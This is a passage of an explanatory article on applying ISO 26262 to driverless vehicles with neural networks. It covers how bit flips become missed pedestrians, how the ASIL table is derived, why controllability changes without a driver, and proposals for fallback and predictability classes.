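# ISO 26262 and driverless vehicles that use neural networks: classifying risk without a driver and showing tolerance to faults

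## What ISO 26262 covers and where neural networks sit in a driverless vehicle

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when these systems malfunction, such as an airbag that fires on a clear motorway or a steering motor that pulls the car to the left. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the current, second edition in December 2018. Carmakers and their suppliers use the standard to work out how much care each system needs and then to show that they took that care.

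*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), which defines the vocabulary of ISO 26262, describes the series as an adaptation of IEC 61508. That older standard covers electronic safety systems across industry. The first edition of ISO 26262 applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second also covers trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, but not mopeds, and adds guidance on semiconductors.

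ISO 26262 does not cover electric shock, fire, smoke and similar hazards unless a malfunction directly causes them. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (ISO, 2018) also excludes nominal performance from its scope, meaning how well a system works when it has no faults. ISO 26262 therefore does not cover the danger from a pedestrian detector that works as specified but misses people in fog, however serious that danger is.

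### The lifecycle, from item to validation

ISO 26262 organises the work around a V-model. Engineers go down the left arm, turning broad safety aims into increasingly detailed requirements and designs, then come up the right arm, testing each level against its requirements.

ISO 26262 starts from the item, which is the system or combination of systems that implements a function at the level of the whole vehicle. HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle-engineering company, pointed out in *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) that the idea dates from self-contained "commodity" systems such as braking and steering, and asked what the item is now that carmakers are moving many functions onto a few central computers. In a driverless vehicle, the function is driving, and the item includes the sensors, computers, brakes and steering.

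Suppose a company is developing a driverless shuttle for city streets. Its engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they list the ways the driving function could malfunction and the situations in which each malfunction might occur. ISO 26262 calls each combination a hazardous event. One example is the shuttle failing to brake while a pedestrian is crossing in front of it. The engineers rate every hazardous event for severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well the people involved could avoid the harm). These ratings determine the event's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A, with the lightest requirements, to D, with the strictest. Events below A are rated QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "no malfunction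 shall prevent the shuttle from braking for a person in its path", which has the same ASIL as the hazardous event.

*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (ISO, 2018) groups these steps as the concept phase. The phase ends with a functional safety concept, which allocates the first safety requirements to parts of the design. For example, the shuttle might be required to detect corrupted output from its perception computer and stop. At the next level down, ISO (2018) calls for technical safety requirements, a technical safety concept and a system architecture. Here the engineers decide which component checks the perception computer, how quickly, and what takes over if the check fails. If two sufficiently independent components each serve the same safety goal, the engineers may give the requirements on them a lower ASIL, which is called ASIL decomposition.

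Hardware and software development follow in parallel. Hardware engineers specify and design the circuits, calculate what share of possible faults their safety mechanisms would catch, and estimate how often random faults would still violate a safety goal. Software engineers specify what the program must do, design its structure, write the code and test it. On the way back up the V, the teams integrate the two and test the complete item. They finish with safety validation, checking on the vehicle that the safety goals are adequate and that the item meets them. The standard also covers production, operation, service and decommissioning.

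### How a flipped bit becomes a missed pedestrian

ISO 26262 distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or an item to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour, caused by a fault.

The shuttle finds pedestrians with a neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses millions of numbers called weights, which no programmer writes. A training procedure adjusts them on example images until the output is mostly right. Each weight is stored in memory as a string of bits. Suppose a neutron produced by cosmic rays in the atmosphere strikes the memory and flips one bit. If the weight was 0.5 in 32-bit floating-point format and the flipped bit is the highest bit of the exponent,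 the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The flipped bit is a fault. The wrong weight is an error, and so are the values the network calculates from it, which can hide the faint pattern of a person at the kerb. If the perception computer then sends out a list of objects that omits the pedestrian, it has failed. The planning software is working correctly, but it receives a list that describes an empty road, so the shuttle does not brake.

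Whether something is called a fault, an error or a failure depends on the level of the system being analysed. ISO notes that a subsystem in an error state could be a fault for the larger system, so what the perception team calls a failure may be the fault from which the team responsible for the whole vehicle starts its analysis.

A bit flip often causes no failure. If the flip had hit the lowest bit of the same weight, the value would have changed by about 0.00000006, with no visible effect on the output. Many memories also have check bits that let the hardware correct a single flip. But a flip that does cause a failure may not crash the computer or turn on a warning light, because the computer keeps producing lists of objects that look normal. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

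### Random and systematic faults

The flipped bit is a random hardware fault. Engineers can't predict when a particular chip will have one, but they can estimate the rate across many chips. ISO assumes that the failure rate, written λ, is constant over time. The probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when that product is small. The usual unit is the FIT, one failure per billion hours. A component rated at 100 FIT has a probability of about 0.0008 of failing in 8,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 100,000 vehicles with one such component each, about 80 would fail over those hours. Random faults can be transient, like the flipped bit, which disappears once the computer rewrites that piece of memory, or permanent, like a wire stuck at one value.

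A systematic fault is one that people introduce during specification, design, coding, training or production. For example, a programmer types "greater than" where the design has "less than", or a team trains a network on images with the wrong labels. Every vehicle with that software has the fault, and the same conditions trigger it each time, so a failure rate per hour is of little use. ISO 26262 instead addresses systematic faults through the way people work, with reviews, design rules and tests that become more demanding as the ASIL rises.

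The two kinds of fault call for different protection. Engineers can run the same program on two processors in lockstep, with a circuit that compares their outputs every cycle. This comparison detects a bit flip in one processor, but it misses a bug in the program because both processors produce the same wrong answer. It would miss the errors of a badly trained network for the same reason. ISO uses a lockstep pair in its vocabulary to illustrate that a failure goes undetected if both processors fail in exactly the same way.

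### Levels of automation and the driving stack

The harm a fault can cause depends on whether a person is ready to take over. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts vehicles on this basis in its standard J3016, from level 0 to level 5.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
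| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Performs the whole driving task in set conditions, and reaches a safe state unaided | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | As level 4, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

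The driving task in the table includes more than steering and braking. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a companion to ISO 26262, uses SAE's definition, which also covers watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole task and is called an automated driving system. The "set conditions" are its operational design domain, for instance certain streets in daylight and dry weather. Only levels 4 and 5 are fully driverless, because at level 3 a person must still be available as the fallback.

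Developers usually divide a driverless vehicle's software, called the driving stack, into stages. The first is perception, where neural networks are most established. These networks turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of nearby objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction networks then estimate where those road users will go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planning stage chooses the vehicle's own path, and methods vary more here. Some developers train a network for it, some write rules and search procedures by hand, and many combine the two. Conventional control software generally turns the chosen path into steering and braking commands.

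An end-to-end system replaces most of these stages with one large network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into a path or a steering command. When the stages are separate, engineers can look for faults in the values passed between them, because those values have a plain meaning. For example, a second program can compare "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead" with the radar. In an end-to-end network, the corresponding values may be thousands of numbers that no engineer can read directly. Partly for this reason, some developers have their networks output object lists as well.

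### When nothing is broken

Even with working hardware and correct code, the shuttle could miss a pedestrian because its network is not good enough at recognising people at dusk. ISO calls this a functional insufficiency, and it is the subject of ISO 21448. That standard lists typical causes, including an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and notes that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

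ISO acknowledges in the same document that one could interpret a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault. It separates the two because their remedies differ, and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. That assumption suits a brake controller, whose correct behaviour engineers can specify in full, better than it suits a trained network. If the shuttle overlooks people in wheelchairs because its training images contained almost none, one engineer may call the dataset a development mistake, and therefore a systematic fault. Another may reply that the network meets its specification and that the specification was inadequate. Both readings are reasonable, but they lead to different documents with different methods.

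Four of those documents are closest to ISO 26262. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse at automation levels 1 to 5. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers the safety of AI components in vehicles, including inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating complete automated driving systems. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, sets out what belongs in the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

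The newer of these documents are already changing. *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, a work programme from the British standards body BSI, includes proposals for a two-part standard on AI safety under the number ISO 8800. The *Road vehicles* project page from DIN, BSI's German counterpart, gives 1 December 2025 as the start of a revision of ISO/TS 5083, eight months after the first edition appeared.

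### Where the third edition stands

ISO 26262 is under revision. The Part 2 entry in DIN's *Road vehicles* listings gives the project's start date as 21 October 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* was still a second working draft in mid-2026. In its *Automotive Standards Update*, the consultancy Omnex expected the Draft International Standard, the version on which national bodies vote, in the fourth quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028.

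The vote came about a year sooner, on 14 October 2026, when ISO opened twelve-week ballots on several parts, including *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), on hardware, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), the guidelines. The ballots should close in early January 2027. BSI opened Parts 7, 8 and 9 to public comment on the same day. It is also taking comments until 7 December 2026 on Part 12, for motorcycles, and on Part 3, which contains the HARA and is being retitled from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". HORIBA MIRA had forecast publication in the fourth quarter of 2027, subject to change. That now looks more likely than Omnex's date, though heavy criticism in the ballots could still cause delay.

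Until then the 2018 edition applies. The draft of the new Part 5 again excludes nominal performance from its scope, so ISO 21448 and related documents will still cover a network that has no fault but does not perform well enough.

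## How the risk table produces an ASIL, and what changes without a driver

Engineers rate a hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, then look up its ASIL in a table in Part 3 of ISO 26262. The ratings take judgement, and controllability is the hardest of the three to judge in a driverless vehicle because engineers have mostly used it to record what a driver could do.

### The classes and the table

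*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reproduces the standard's class descriptions. The frequencies and percentages in the table below come from the standard's first edition, as cited in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

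| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low: less than once a year for most drivers | Simple: at least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: a few times a year | Normal: at least 90% can avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Medium: once a month or more | Difficult or impossible: fewer than 90% can avoid it |
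| 4 | (no such class) | High: almost every drive | (no such class) |

Analysts can base the severity classes on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (the worst). An event is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 5 or 6, S2 if the same is true for grade 3 or above, and S1 if it is true for any grade.

Exposure leaves out how often the fault occurs, because the analysts assume the fault has already happened. The ASIL determines how much work goes into making the fault rare, so counting that rarity when assigning the ASIL would be circular.

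With the three classes chosen, the analysts read off the level:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
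| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The sum of the three class numbers determines each of the 36 entries. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. Half of the entries are QM and only one is D.

The sum doesn't work if any class is 0, because a single zero rules out an ASIL. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) rates unintended acceleration in a truck with a human driver as S3 and E4, but as C0 because the driver would brake instinctively. The resulting rating is QM, even though the numbers add up to 7.

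Suppose a fault in the steering motor of an ordinary car makes the car pull gently towards the oncoming lane. A head-on crash could kill, so the severity is S3. The car is near oncoming traffic on almost every drive, so the exposure is E4. The pull is weak, and at least 99 drivers in 100 would easily hold the wheel straight, so the controllability is C1. The sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives ASIL B.

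If the same motor is in a car with no steering wheel, severity and exposure stay the same. Nobody inside can hold the car straight, and an oncoming driver has very little time to get out of the way, so controllability is C3. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D.

A real analysis covers many such events. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) examined a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane by steering. They listed 24 functions and applied seven prompts to each, such as "loss of function" and "incorrect direction". They identified 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to one or more of five hazards. They then assessed the hazards in 48 driving situations, which differed in speed, type of road, what the driver was doing and whether pedestrians were present. Each hazard kept the worst ASIL it received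 in any situation, even if drivers could easily correct the fault in the other 47.

### If nobody can avoid the harm

When controllability is always C3, only the right-hand column of the table is left:

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S1** | QM | QM | A | B |
| **S2** | QM | A | B | C |
| **S3** | A | B | C | D |

An event that was C2 with a driver usually moves up one level, and an event that was C1 moves up two. Events that no driver could have controlled keep the same level. A quarter of the entries are now QM, compared with half in the full table, and every potentially fatal event gets at least ASIL A.

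These shifts cost money because a higher ASIL demands considerably more rigour in development, as Khastgir and colleagues point out. Carmakers therefore have an incentive to argue for a lower one. With controllability fixed, they can argue only about severity and exposure. They can lower severity by limiting the vehicle's speed. They can also keep the vehicle out of certain situations, which makes exposure partly a design choice, as a later section explains.

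### Whose reactions count

Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through "the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with support from external measures. A note explains that these persons can include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle. Brewer and colleagues, who worked from the 2011 edition, quote the same definition and list. Short accounts of ISO 26262 often describe controllability more narrowly, as the driver's ability to avoid harm. Under that description, C3 would follow automatically for every driverless vehicle.

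Under the standard's text, a pedestrian who jumps aside counts toward controllability, and so does a driver in the next lane who brakes in time. Passengers count too, although few could do much about a steering fault at speed, even with an emergency stop button.

When a vehicle is empty, such as a robotaxi on its way to collect someone, only people outside it can be hurt or prevent the harm. Analysts have to judge whether those people would notice the danger and have time to act. They might rate controllability as C1 for a vehicle that moves slowly with flashing lights and C3 for one that moves with the traffic.

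Stolte and colleagues worked through such a case in full, which is rare, because companies normally keep their hazard analyses confidential. Their vehicle is a truck that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways. It drives without anyone on board or supervising it, at no more than 12 km/h, and follows a leading vehicle that does the actual work. Experts from the companies and institutions in the project agreed on the ratings over several rounds of meetings. Some of the main ones were:

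| Malfunction | S | E | C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck steers further or faster than its specification allows | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| The truck drifts slowly into the right lane in front of a car | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| The truck drifts slowly into the right lane, hidden behind another truck | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| The truck does not stop for a person standing in front of a parked car | S2 | E2 | C1 | QM |
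| The truck does not stop for a parked car with people inside | S0 | E2 | C3 | QM |

The first malfunction could swing the truck across the motorway to the far guardrail, and other drivers would struggle to avoid it. In a slow drift, the truck moves sideways at about 0.4 metres per second, so drivers who can see it can easily brake or steer around it. If a lorry ahead blocks their view, they have less time, so the experts chose C2.

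The event involving the person in front of the parked car is rated QM partly because that person can step aside. At 12 km/h, the truck needs 15 seconds to cover 50 metres. If only a driver's reactions counted, controllability would be C3, the sum would be 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, and the event would be ASIL A. Whether ISO 26262 imposes any special requirements on obstacle detection in this vehicle therefore depends on how "persons involved" is defined.

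That result is uncomfortable because it gives the manufacturer credit for the agility of the person in danger. The 99% threshold for C1 offers some protection if analysts apply it to everyone who might be there, including people who may not step aside at all, such as someone changing a wheel with their back to the truck or lying injured beside the car. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that their severity and controllability ratings are based entirely on expert judgement.

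The reactions of other road users also shaped the design. An early safety goal, to keep the truck from crossing the edge of the hard shoulder, required high ASILs for the sensors, control logic and steering. The team then treated violent steering and slow drifting separately. It assigned the ASIL D requirement to a limit on the steering angle and lowered the rest of the lane-keeping function to ASIL B, because surrounding drivers can cope with a slow drift.

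The driverless shuttle in the previous section would get no such relief. At 30 km/h, it covers 10 metres in 1.2 seconds. A pedestrian on a crossing who realises only at that distance that it won't brake has little chance of getting out of the way. Controllability is therefore C3, which with S3 and E4 makes the failure to brake ASIL D.

### Lane centring from level 1 to level 5

Brewer and colleagues, at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, compared the ratings for lane centring across the SAE levels. They split level 2 in two, according to whether the driver is still paying attention:

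| Hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too little and leaves the lane | B | B | D | D |
| Steers too much and leaves the lane | D | D | D | D |
| Switches off unexpectedly | B | B | D | D |
| Hands over control to or from the driver improperly | B | B | D | D (at levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| Obstructs other vehicle systems | B | B | D | D |

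Four of the five hazards rise by two ASIL levels when there is no driver. The fifth, excessive steering, is ASIL D with or without an attentive driver.

The jump comes within level 2, where the rules of use still require a person to supervise. The analysts treated an inattentive driver as foreseeable misuse, which a manufacturer should expect even though the manual forbids it. They cited simulator studies in which less than an hour of automated driving delayed drivers' braking by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres in 1.5 seconds. Other research they cited suggests that drivers may need around 10 seconds to refocus on the road.

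A manufacturer could justify the lower ratings with a system that reliably keeps the driver attentive, but Brewer and colleagues note that this system would need its own functional safety assessment. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, also concluded from a workshop that engineers need to re-examine controllability where a human and a machine share control.

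Brewer and colleagues focus on controllability when they discuss the difficulty of applying ASILs across automation levels. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for levels 4 and 5. Some of those vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, and no regulation required a second system that could step in after a failure. They therefore chose C3, the most conservative value. They add that other systems might improve controllability if they were sufficiently independent, but did not assume any were present.

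The D ratings at levels 4 and 5 therefore come from a cautious assumption. The analysts did not study how well other road users could avoid a car that leaves its lane. The assumption is reasonable for a passenger car at motorway speed, and Stolte and colleagues also expect controllability to be very low at these levels when passengers are on board. The assumption may be too strict for a slow, empty vehicle.

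Fixing controllability at C3 also hides differences between cars. A level 3 car whose driver can take over after a warning gets the same ratings as a level 5 car with no controls. So does a level 4 car with a complete backup steering system, because the table has no class for a car that can handle a failure without a driver. Some researchers propose redefining controllability to account for such backups, and the next section examines their proposals.

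### Parts that earned their rating with a driver

A driverless vehicle may reuse a steering motor or brake controller that its supplier developed for ordinary cars, along with the part's existing ASIL. Philip Koopman, who originated the UL 4600 safety standard, warned in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) that this rating may depend on a driver who could compensate if the part failed. If the carmaker removes the driver but keeps the rating, the safety argument relies on an assumption that is no longer true.

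Brewer and colleagues rated the sudden loss of electric power steering assistance ASIL B. In an ordinary car, the driver can still steer through the mechanical linkage, with more effort. In a driverless car with the same hardware, the motor does all the steering, so if it stops, nothing turns the wheels. That failure is closer to loss of steering in a steer-by-wire system, which they rated ASIL D.

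The part meets ASIL B, and its paperwork is correct for the vehicle the supplier had in mind. An engineer who checks only that every part has a valid certificate will therefore miss the problem.

The planned response to a fault can become invalid in the same way. If a driver is present, a power-steering controller that detects a fault can fade out its assistance and light a warning lamp. Brewer and colleagues concluded that this may no longer be a safe state at level 3 and above, or at level 2 if the driver is not engaged. Fading out the assistance remains an option if a second system can steer in the meantime, for instance by braking the wheels on one side. Otherwise the steering has to keep working after a first fault.

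The same reasoning applies to faults outside the automated driving system. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall* points out that the automation must now deal with many equipment malfunctions that drivers used to handle. A person who feels the car pull to one side will correct it and probably slow down. A driverless car does so only if its engineers anticipated the problem. Severity and exposure may also change, because people will use driverless vehicles differently. For example, a robotaxi that operates all night in a city centre encounters situations that a commuter's car rarely does.

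These problems arise because ISO 26262 was written with human-driven vehicles in mind. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) makes this point and gives airbags, stability control and emergency brake assist as examples of the systems the standard was meant for. Koopman has since argued more generally, in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, that current standards are probably inadequate because removing the driver violates their implicit assumptions.

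The remedy for a reused part is fairly clear. The carmaker has to repeat the hazard analysis for the whole driverless vehicle and trace the new ASILs down to each part. It can then ask the supplier for a version that meets a stricter ASIL or add an independent backup.

### Class numbers are ranks

The table has weaknesses unrelated to automation. Its class numbers rank events without measuring how far apart they are, yet the table's entries match a sum of those numbers, which treats every step as equal.

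This is defensible for controllability. The share of people who fail to avoid the harm is at most 1% in C1, at most 10% in C2 and more than 10% in C3, so the second boundary is ten times the first. If all the classes were spaced this way, adding their numbers would amount to multiplying the underlying quantities, as on a logarithmic scale. The exposure classes are less regular. Frequency rises by a factor of perhaps four from a few times a year to once a month, then by a factor of about 40 from once a month to almost every drive, for someone who commutes by car.

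Severity is harder still, because no one has agreed on how many severe injuries equal one death. The table nevertheless weighs them against each other, giving the same ASIL to a possibly fatal event that could arise a few times a year (S3, E2) as to a severe but survivable one that could arise every month (S2, E3). S3 is also the highest class, so a fault that would kill one person gets the same severity rating as one that would kill everyone on a bus.

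In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that tables of this kind can give the same rating to very different risks, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. They can do worse than chance when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Driving largely fits that pattern, since scrapes are common and deaths are rare.

The ASIL table can produce the same error. For example, if the situation behind one S3 event arises once a month (E3) and 11% of people would fail to avoid the harm (C3), the event is rated ASIL C. If the situation behind another S3 event arises every two weeks (also E3) and 9% would fail to avoid the harm (C2), that event is rated ASIL B. If the fault were always present, the first event would cause harm about 1.3 times a year and the second about 2.3 times, so the event with the lower ASIL is nearly twice as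 dangerous.

### How far twelve experts agreed

Cox's argument assumes that analysts know which class an event belongs to. Khastgir and colleagues tested this assumption with a group of 12 people who had experience of automotive safety assessments, eight of whom had taken part in the international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The participants rated two hazardous events for a small driverless pod: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking when it should not. The pod had a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals.

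The participants worked in three groups of four, and each group had to agree on its ratings. The groups rated the same two events in each of four 25-minute rounds. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds but kept one moderator at each table. Before the third round, they handed out rules for choosing the severity and controllability classes.

| Round | Rules provided | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
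|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Still different | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group rated the pod hitting a person as QM, meaning it needed no ASIL, while the other two chose ASIL C. All three had agreed that the severity was S3. An S3 event can be QM only if exposure and controllability add up to 3 or less, or if one of them is zero. The group that chose QM must therefore have believed that the situation was rare, easy to escape, or both.

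The rules gave numerical bands for severity, based on the type of obstacle, the speed of the pod and the speed of whatever it hit, and for controllability, based on braking strength, distance, time to collision and the pod's speed. In the third round every group gave a different ASIL for both events, although the researchers had expected the groups to converge. Disagreement over controllability grew. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but for the first event exposure varied more than severity or controllability.

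The three groups agreed only in the fourth round, and only on the braking event, which they all rated ASIL A. This was partly a coincidence, because two groups had rated the event's severity S1 and the third S2.

Khastgir and colleagues conclude that rules have the potential to make ratings more reliable, and they plan to refine theirs. The experiment gives that conclusion little support. By the fourth round, the participants had discussed the same events three times with changing partners, and this alone could have brought their ratings closer together. No comparison group worked through the later rounds without the rules. Three groups and two events are also too few to measure how common such disagreement is. But the study does show that experienced specialists can rate the same event as far apart as QM and ASIL C.

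The controllability rules had two problems. When the pod could brake hard but was less than 6 metres and less than one second from an obstacle, the rules gave C2 below 11 km/h, C1 from 11 to 16 km/h and C3 above that. Under these rules, speeding up from 10 to 12 km/h would make the event easier to control. They also mainly measured how well the pod could stop, whereas ISO defines controllability by how well people can react.

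All three groups attributed their differences to the participants' perspectives. One group pointed to experience and training, and another said that experts from different cultures perceived severity and exposure differently. A single team can also be inconsistent. Stolte and colleagues gave ASIL A to a fault in which the operator's display shows the wrong mode and the truck then drifts into traffic. Elsewhere in the same analysis, they described the drift and the likely collision in the same words but chose higher classes, which resulted in ASIL B.

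### The case for a coarse scale

Engineers can reply that the table does not need to be precise, because it is only used to choose among five sets of requirements, and nobody knows the chance of a particular crash well enough to justify finer divisions. Carmakers and their suppliers also need a common language, so that when a carmaker orders an ASIL D brake controller, both sides know which requirements apply without agreeing on a probability of death. Keeping the worst rating from any situation adds some margin, because a low rating in one situation cannot cancel a high rating in another.

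Shared guidance can narrow the differences between analysts. SAE published J2980, a guide to choosing the three classes, in 2015 and revised it in 2018, according to EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work*. Khastgir and colleagues found the first version lacking in detail, with a single table for severity and nothing comparable for exposure or controllability. They also cite an argument from a review of risk analysis in other industries that prescribing one method makes results easier to compare but does not make them accurate.

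The defence is reasonable for familiar systems such as brakes and steering, which engineers have rated for long enough to form common habits. An error of one level is tolerable if the whole industry makes it in the same direction. The defence is weaker for driverless vehicles. The lane-centring analysts assumed C3 from the start, while the roadworks team counted on passing motorists to help avoid harm. Those two choices can put the same fault two levels apart, and J2980 was little help to the roadworks team because it did not cover driving on the hard shoulder.

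## Keeping the table: measuring fallback and predictability in place of driver control

Controllability alone can move an event by two ASIL levels. In an example from *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analyses written by language models, a car travelling at 40 km/h is slowing at an urban junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The expert rating is S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. A language model agreed on severity and exposure but chose C3, which gives ASIL D. The benchmark counts this as an error because the car has enough room and a driver could intervene. A driverless car has the same room, but analysts need a reason other than driver intervention to believe that it will stop.

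Some researchers want to keep severity, exposure and the table but base controllability partly on what the vehicle can do. The most detailed proposal is *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026). Three of its six authors work at Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck company owned by Daimler Truck. The paper divides controllability into transferability, the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback in time, and predictability, how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

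They quote ISO 26262 as defining controllability by the reactions of the driver, although the 2018 text already counts people outside the vehicle. Monkhouse traces this broader idea to European research projects of the early 1990s, before the standard existed, where controllability meant how likely the person in danger was to control the situation. Predictability is therefore a new way of measuring something analysts may already consider. Transferability is a bigger change, because it gives a machine credit that the standard gives to people.

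### Handing over to a fallback

A fallback is whatever takes over when the main driving system fails, such as a second computer that can bring a truck to a stop on the hard shoulder. The time available depends on the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Shinde and colleagues define transferability as the ability to switch to the fallback and reach a stable, low-risk state within that interval, without creating new hazards for anyone inside or outside the vehicle. They propose four classes:

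| Class | Fallback | Typical end point |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Fully redundant, with no interruption | Consistently reaches a minimal-risk location |
| T1 | Reliable but with reduced functions | Hard shoulder or other safe place |
| T2 | Works only in some conditions | Controlled stop in lane |
| T3 | Missing, or often too late | Unsafe or undefined |

To support a class, engineers keep a record for each demand on the fallback. They note the operating conditions, type of fault, scene, manoeuvre and assumed time interval. They also record how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach its final state, and where it stopped. Finally, they estimate the probability of success and give a confidence interval.

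The class depends on the lower end of that interval. Suppose a fallback works in all of 20 tests. A fallback that works only 86% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the 95% lower confidence bound is 86%. Raising the bound to 99%, the boundary for C1, would take 299 tests without a failure, and raising it to 99.9% would take almost 3,000.

Each result also applies only to the declared operating conditions and type of fault. A company with 10 sets of conditions and 20 types of fault would need nearly 60,000 tests to reach 99% for every combination. Shinde and colleagues recognise the problem and expect the better classes to require accelerated testing and methods for estimating rare events, but they don't set a success rate for any class.

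The deadline is also unclear. Their definition requires the vehicle to reach its final state within the fault-tolerant time interval, but one set of class criteria is based only on how soon the fallback starts. On a motorway, a truck braking gently from 90 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 12.5 seconds to stop, while a steering fault could take it out of its lane in a second or two. If the truck has to stop before the deadline, hardly any fallback would qualify. If the fallback only has to start by then, engineers also need to show that it will keep working until the truck has stopped.

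The most useful part of the proposal may be its comparison of the fallback engineers designed with the one the vehicle can achieve on a particular road. A truck's designers might claim T1 because it can pull onto the hard shoulder. Where snow or parked vehicles block the shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The gap is the achievable class minus the designed class, here 2 − 1 = 1. The company must then qualify its claim, do more testing or keep the truck off such roads. With a gap of 2 or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the company changes the design or the operational design domain. An ASIL would not reveal this gap, because it sets how carefully engineers must build the fallback and doesn't measure whether the vehicle has somewhere to stop.

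### What other road users can anticipate

Shinde and colleagues define predictability as the extent to which affected road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour before they must commit to a response. A vehicle can be predictable without driving like a human. Engineers would monitor predictability through four channels.

The contextual conformity channel compares the vehicle's motion with a model of the motions people would expect in that situation. If 1% of the motions in the model are at least as unlikely as the observed one, the value is 0.01. Engineers can build the model from recorded human driving, simulations or learned predictors. An unusual motion is not necessarily unsafe, because the model may include human drivers' bad habits.

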